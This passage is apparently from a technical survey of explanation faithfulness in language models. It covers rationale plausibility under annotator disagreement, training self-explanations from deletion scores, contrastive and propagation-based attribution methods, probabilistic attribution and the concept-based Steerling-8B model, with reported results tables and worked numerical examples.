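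The attributions came from a method based on Shapley values, which ranked the sentences and words of the passage by their effect on the answer. A fixed template then turned the top result into a statement. When the question was who patented an engine in 1805, for example, the word version stated that the most important token was "Arthur", and the sentence version quoted the whole sentence about Arthur Woolf's patent. In another version, a language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent English. The gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, were:

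| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Free text, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Free text, reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The top sentence helped more than a justification written after the answer, but less than step-by-step reasoning written before it. Fluency didn't help. For Llama, the rewritten attributions produced only a tenth of the gain that the plain sentence did.

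However, these gains can also come from what an explanation reveals about the passage, which the judge doesn't receive in the prompts that Hong and Roth print. An explanation that quotes or paraphrases the passage can supply facts that the judge needs for the second question. In one successful case, the reasoning mentioned that the passage discussed an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The judge had predicted that the model would give 1890 as the Eastern office's founding date, but with this reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The reasoning gave the judge information about the passage, but not necessarily about the model.

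For Llama, the top-ranked sentence raised the judge's score by 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one raised it by 4.5, so the ranking mattered. When the judge predicted one model's answers from another model's reasoning, it still got 79% to 98% of the gain it got from the first model's own reasoning. Most of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from information about the task that any of the three models could have supplied. Single words may have helped the judge little partly because they contain so little of the passage, and they might be more useful to someone who can read the whole text.

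The results also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 judged the explanations from Llama, reasoning still gave a 17.9-point gain, but the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The two judges made exactly the same prediction in 53% of cases when they had the reasoning, 29% when they had the top sentence and 14% when they had the rewritten attribution. With the top sentence, they agreed on whether the model would answer at all in only 40% of cases. The finding that step-by-step reasoning helps most is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the benefit from sentence attributions is uncertain. Hong and Roth do not establish how closely either judge resembles a human reader.

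### When annotators mark different words

Standard plausibility scores compare an explanation with a single human rationale, as if each text had one correct answer. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people mark different words, using 20,000 English posts from the HateXplain dataset with three annotators each, and 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments with two expert annotators. Agreement on the marked words, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

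One English post attacks people who support immigration. The first annotator marked six words, the second eight and the third five. The usual solution is a majority vote, which keeps the six words that at least two people marked and drops "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", which only the second annotator marked. That annotator had labelled the post offensive and the other two hate speech, so the annotators were partly justifying different answers.

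Two models explained their labels for this post. One, trained on majority rationales, labelled it hate speech and selected exactly the six majority words. The other learned from graded rationales, in which a word counts for more if more annotators marked it. It labelled the post offensive and selected all nine words that anyone had marked. Their token F1 scores depend on whose rationale counts as correct:

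| Correct rationale | Model with six words | Model with nine words |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Every word that anyone marked | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| First annotator | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second annotator | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Third annotator | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Under the majority vote, the nine-word model loses points for agreeing with the only annotator who chose the same label. The second annotator's selection would score 0.71 against the majority, lower than either model's score. A low plausibility score can therefore mean that an explanation matches a reasonable annotator whom the others outvoted.

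Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded rationales generally work better in training, but their results are mixed. One method trains BERT's attention weights to match human rationales. Its best graded version on the English posts raised token F1 there from 0.651 to 0.681, but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.655 on the Portuguese comments. Graded rationales may help more when annotators disagree more, as they did on the English posts, but two datasets and a single random seed are not enough to establish this.

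People also disagree when they rate finished explanations. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's highlights for 40 posts on a scale of 1 to 5. For a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility scores ranged from 1 to 4. The five also rated faithfulness by judging whether the prediction would change if the highlighted words were removed. For one post, four of them gave the top score, which shows only that they found the highlights convincing.

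## Large language models that name their own evidence

A large language model can classify a text without any training for the task. The user supplies the text and asks for its sentiment, and can then ask which word mattered most. Given "I hate waking up early", a model might answer "negative" and then "hate".

The second answer looks like a rationale, but it lacks the guarantee of a select-then-predict model, whose predictor receives only the selected words. Here the model had the whole sentence as input when it produced the label, and the word it names afterwards need not match whatever determined that label. "Hate" may have determined the label, or it may just be the word most people would give as the reason, which a model trained on human writing can easily supply.

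A developer could restore the guarantee by giving only the named words to the model in a new session and treating the new answer as the decision. But removing the context could change the label, as it does with FRESH. Alternatively, the developer could keep the original decision and train the model to explain it more faithfully.

### Learning to explain from deletion scores

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied self-explanations from two versions of Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Tulu-2 builds on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the results may not apply to current models.

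The models labelled tweets as positive or negative (Sentiment140), decided how two sentences relate (SNLI) and sorted news headlines into four topics (AGNews). They explained each label in one of three styles:

- Attribution. The model names the most important word, such as "hate".
- Redaction. The model repeats the sentence with that word blanked out.
- Counterfactual. The model edits the sentence so that the label should change, as in "I love waking up early".

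Software can check these explanations, unlike the prose explanations that Hong and Roth studied. It makes the change that the explanation implies, gives the new text to the model in a separate session and checks whether the label changes. For an attribution-style explanation, it blanks out the named word. The faithfulness score is the share of explanations for which the label changes.

To create training examples, Doi and colleagues used occlusion, blanking out one word at a time and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The word that causes the largest drop when blanked out becomes the correct answer in the attribution style and the blank in the redaction style. For counterfactuals, the model also suggests a replacement that fits its second most probable label. They trained each model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its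 other abilities.

The scores on 5,000 new texts per task, before and after training, were:

| Style and model size | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 7B | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| Attribution, 13B | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction, 7B | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| Redaction, 13B | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
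| Counterfactual, 7B | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| Counterfactual, 13B | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Fifteen of the 18 scores rose. Training on the correct labels instead left most scores unchanged or lower, so the gains don't come simply from practice at the task.

Often no single word decides a tweet's label, as when the tweet contains both "hate" and "awful", so a score of 0.3 is better than it sounds. On 1,000 training tweets, blanking out the word chosen by occlusion changed the untrained 7B model's label 34.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the word the model named itself. With only two labels, the label changes when its probability falls below one half. If blanking out any single word would do this, blanking out the word occlusion chooses will too, because that word lowers the probability most. So 34.2% is about the best that one-word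 answers could do for the untrained model on these tweets. The trained model's 30.0% on new tweets is not far below that.

The attribution style generalised best. With no limit on how many words the models could name, its score on tweets rose from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model. The 13B model trained on tweets also improved by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews, while models trained in the other two styles performed poorly on new tasks. Skills also transferred between styles. A model trained only to name important words in tweets became better at blanking them out and replacing them.

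In Doi and colleagues' results, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on AGNews and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI after training in the attribution style, though it rose on tweets. They nevertheless report no significant drop in classification accuracy. A less certain classifier may change its label more easily whichever word is blanked out, so some of the gain may come from that uncertainty rather than from better explanations. Blanking out random words would show how much, but the main results don't include that comparison. The training examples also describe the model as it was before training, while the test is run on the trained model.

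### Which number to explain

Attribution methods can explain a language model's answer without asking the model for an explanation, but they need a numerical output to analyze. An ordinary classifier has one score per class, whereas a language model calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary each time it produces a token. For a one-word label, the obvious choice is the logit of that word.

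Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain the difference between two logits instead, because people usually want to know why a model chose one token over another. For a token that the model got wrong, the target is

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

Using the difference between two labels' logits as the target cancels the effect of words that raise both equally. Suppose the word "sentiment" in the user's question raises the logits of both "negative" and "positive" by 4, because it makes any sentiment label more likely. "Hate" raises "negative" by 3 and lowers "positive" by 1. If the target is the logit of "negative" alone, "sentiment" scores 4 and "hate" scores 3, so "sentiment" seems more important. If the target is the logit of "negative" minus that of "positive", "sentiment" scores 0 and "hate" scores 4.

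The next problem is how to trace that number back through attention. An attention layer adds up value vectors from the available tokens, using weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values, measured by their effect on the target, are 3 and −1. The result is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2

If the weights are treated as fixed, layer-wise relevance propagation can simply give the tokens 2.4 and −0.2. A variant called CP-LRP does this. But a token can also matter by changing where the attention goes. AttnLRP, the variant that Tan and colleagues use, therefore propagates relevance through the weights as well. The effect of slightly raising the score behind token j's weight αⱼ is

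αⱼ × (vⱼ − v̄)

where vⱼ is the token's value and v̄ is the weighted average, here 2.2. This gives 0.64 for the first token and −0.64 for the second, so shifting attention towards the first token raises the result and shifting it towards the second lowers it.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also uses both routes, giving the values and the attention weights equal influence. It starts from the output vector of the chosen token and carries this target vector back through the layers, so that every input position ends up with its own version of it. A token's score is the dot product of the vector at its position and the token's embedding. LTP needs one forward and one backward pass.

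### Film reviews and real failures

Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with IMDb film reviews and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They used versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that replace embeddings with zeros. Disruption measures the probability of the correct answer without the highest-scoring tokens (lower is better), and recovery measures it when only those tokens remain from the review or passage (higher is better). The scores cover a range of token counts, and the last two columns give recovery minus disruption:

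| Method | IMDb: disruption | IMDb: recovery | IMDb: difference | SQuAD: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Gradient | 84.52 | 84.58 | 0.06 | −3.27 |
| Gradient times input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 | 29.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 | 61.61 |
| Attention, averaged | 79.89 | 91.42 | 11.53 | 72.40 |
| DePass | 85.49 | 69.65 | −15.84 | 59.16 |
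| LTP | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 | 74.78 |

Averaged attention weights almost matched LTP on SQuAD, where one passage usually contains the answer, but LTP did clearly better on IMDb, where the evidence is spread across many words. DePass, which tracks each token's contribution forwards through the network, did much worse than random scores on IMDb. It also took 5,452 seconds on SQuAD, compared with 129 for LTP.

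In BERT, the gradient norm was the best way to find a decisive planted shortcut token, while here the gradient was no better than chance. The models and the kind of evidence both differ, so neither result shows which method to use elsewhere.

The comparison also omits some strong competitors, including LIME, Shapley values and AttnLRP, even though LTP's treatment of attention weights comes from AttnLRP. Deletion with zeros is another weakness because it can give the model unfamiliar inputs. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this and compared LTP with a different kind of intervention, but only for the model's attention heads, not for words.

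Using small Qwen3 models, Tan and colleagues applied attribution to mistakes on four standard benchmarks: instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and long tasks with software tools (GAIA2). To explain a failure, they needed the first wrong token and a replacement that would have led to a correct answer. They found a suitable pair for 41% of the failures on MATH but only 17% to 21% on the other three benchmarks.

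The heatmap of the input was enough to suggest a cause for most of the usable failures outside mathematics. In one case, the user asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against this choice, whereas it did in a larger model. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. One was a wrong digit in 1.0175 raised to the 20th power, where the fault probably lies in the calculation rather than in any input word.

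Masking tests on 60 failures support the use of relevance propagation. With AttnLRP, masking an average of 1.7 top-ranked tokens was enough to make the model drop its wrong token. The average was 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient, which failed in 3.3% of cases. However, the model may have replaced the wrong token with another wrong one.

Reading the heatmaps was less objective. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on how well attribution explained a failure in 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to relevant tokens. To make that diagnosis, someone has to decide which tokens should have been relevant. Here, a mismatch between the heatmap and human judgement can expose the model's mistake, but only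 if the heatmap is faithful.

### Replacing a word with every possible word

A longer answer consists of many tokens, each with its own logit. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain the probability of the whole response r to a prompt p. The score of prompt token i is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ]

"Unknown" means averaged over the whole vocabulary:

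P(r | p with token i unknown) = Σ_w P(w | rest of the prompt) × P(r | p with w in position i)

Language models calculate the probability of a token from the text before it, whereas the first factor also depends on the text after it. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step, because P(w | rest of the prompt) is proportional to

P(w | text before) × P(text after | text before, w)

Both of these are probabilities that the model can calculate, so the method needs no mask token, zero vector or other artificial baseline. Unlikely replacements get little weight, so the score depends mostly on texts that are plausible under the model.

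Suppose the response to "not good" is "negative", and the only possible first words are "not", with a probability of 0.2, and "very", with 0.8. The probability of "negative" is 0.9 after "not good" and 0.05 after "very good". With the first word unknown, it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

so "not" has a score of log(0.9/0.22) = 1.41. Now suppose that the surrounding text makes "not" 95% likely. The average rises to 0.86 and the score falls to 0.05, although replacing "not" with "very" would still reverse the answer. A low score can therefore mean that a word has no effect, or that the other words give it away. Shilpika and colleagues also calculate how uncertain the model is about each word given the rest of the prompt, which helps to separate the two cases.

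In one example, a small Llama model was given a text headed "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. Its answer was muddled. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning the model preferred other tokens there. Changing the heading to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer.

Shilpika and colleagues compared the method on six models with LIME, occlusion, two gradient methods and a replacement method. They report that it was usually better than the others or close behind, but the test used only seven prompts, and no model had more than two billion parameters. The method also takes a lot of computation because it tries the entire vocabulary in every prompt position, so they suggest trying only the most probable replacements.

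### A model trained to handle missing words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Guide Labs published in August 2026, changes the model instead of the attribution method. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns during training what a missing word means.

The paper calls its two conditions for faithfulness agreement and validity. Agreement means that if the scores imply that a change to the input will move the logit by Δ̂ and it actually moves by Δ, then

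|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. Validity means that training covered such changes.

Steerling-8B's training task is meant to make its attributions valid. The model is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after a random share of the tokens, from none to all, are replaced with a mask token, so the mask token comes to mean that there is no information at that position. Guide Labs scores the input words using integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline.

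The model also has a layer that divides its final internal vector into concepts. More than 33,000 of them have names, which an automated system used to label the training text. Many others have no names, and a residual holds whatever is left over. The logit of each output token is exactly the sum of the three parts:

logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

### What the design costs

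After training on about 1.35 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the other models also differed in data and design. A better test compared smaller models trained with and without the concept layer. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters.

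### Testing the criticisms of gradients and deletion

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* criticises gradients for measuring the effect of tiny changes when people want to know what happens if a word is removed. This criticism is correct for plain gradients, which can be close to zero even for a very important word.

The paper includes integrated gradients in this criticism, yet Steerling-8B uses them. A mask baseline doesn't solve the problem. In the toy classifier for "not good", masking "not" lowers the score by 4, masking "good" lowers it by 1, and masking both lowers it by 2. No pair of word scores predicts all three drops, because 4 and 1 do not add up to 2. The closest pair is 3 for "not" and 0 for "good", which misses each drop by 1. The tolerance ξ would therefore have to be at least 1, half of the classifier's score for the full text.

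Standard integrated gradients changes all the words together and gives 2.5 and −0.5. These scores predict the effect of masking both words but are wrong by 1.5 for each word alone. If the calculation changes one word at a time, the scores are right for single words but wrong for the pair. Masking each word and running the model again would give these same scores without gradients. The published formula could describe either calculation.

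Validity is also incomplete. Training uses either a mask token or a real token, never a blend of the two. The paper's statement that the path from the mask token to the real word passes through states seen in training is therefore true only of the path's two ends.

The paper makes the common criticism of deletion that ordinary models have not learned to handle missing words. The experiments by Hase and colleagues support this, since a classifier's accuracy depended heavily on how words were removed.

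Post-hoc methods can work without special training, as the gradient norm did when it found planted tokens in BERT, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Concepts compared with rationales

Both Steerling-8B and select-then-predict models make the prediction pass through something that people can inspect. In a select-then-predict model, this is a set of words. In Steerling-8B, it is a set of concepts calculated from all the available text, so every input word can still affect the output. Steerling-8B's word scores are estimates and don't exclude any words. The model therefore doesn't have to discard context, a step that reduced FRESH's accuracy.

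Concepts can carry hidden information, as in the full-stop code. A concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its name misleading even though the sum of contributions would still be exact. Guide Labs uses several training measures to discourage this. The paper's measure of how much of a prediction the concepts explain counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it does not show how much the named ones explain alone. All four of the paper's interpretability measures concern concepts, so good results on them would not show that the word scores are faithful.

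The trained mask token could still be useful for rationales. If a developer masked everything outside a selection and used the resulting prediction as the decision, the hidden words could not affect it directly. The input would also resemble the heavily masked texts Steerling-8B was trained on, whereas an ordinary classifier would receive a fragment unlike its training texts.
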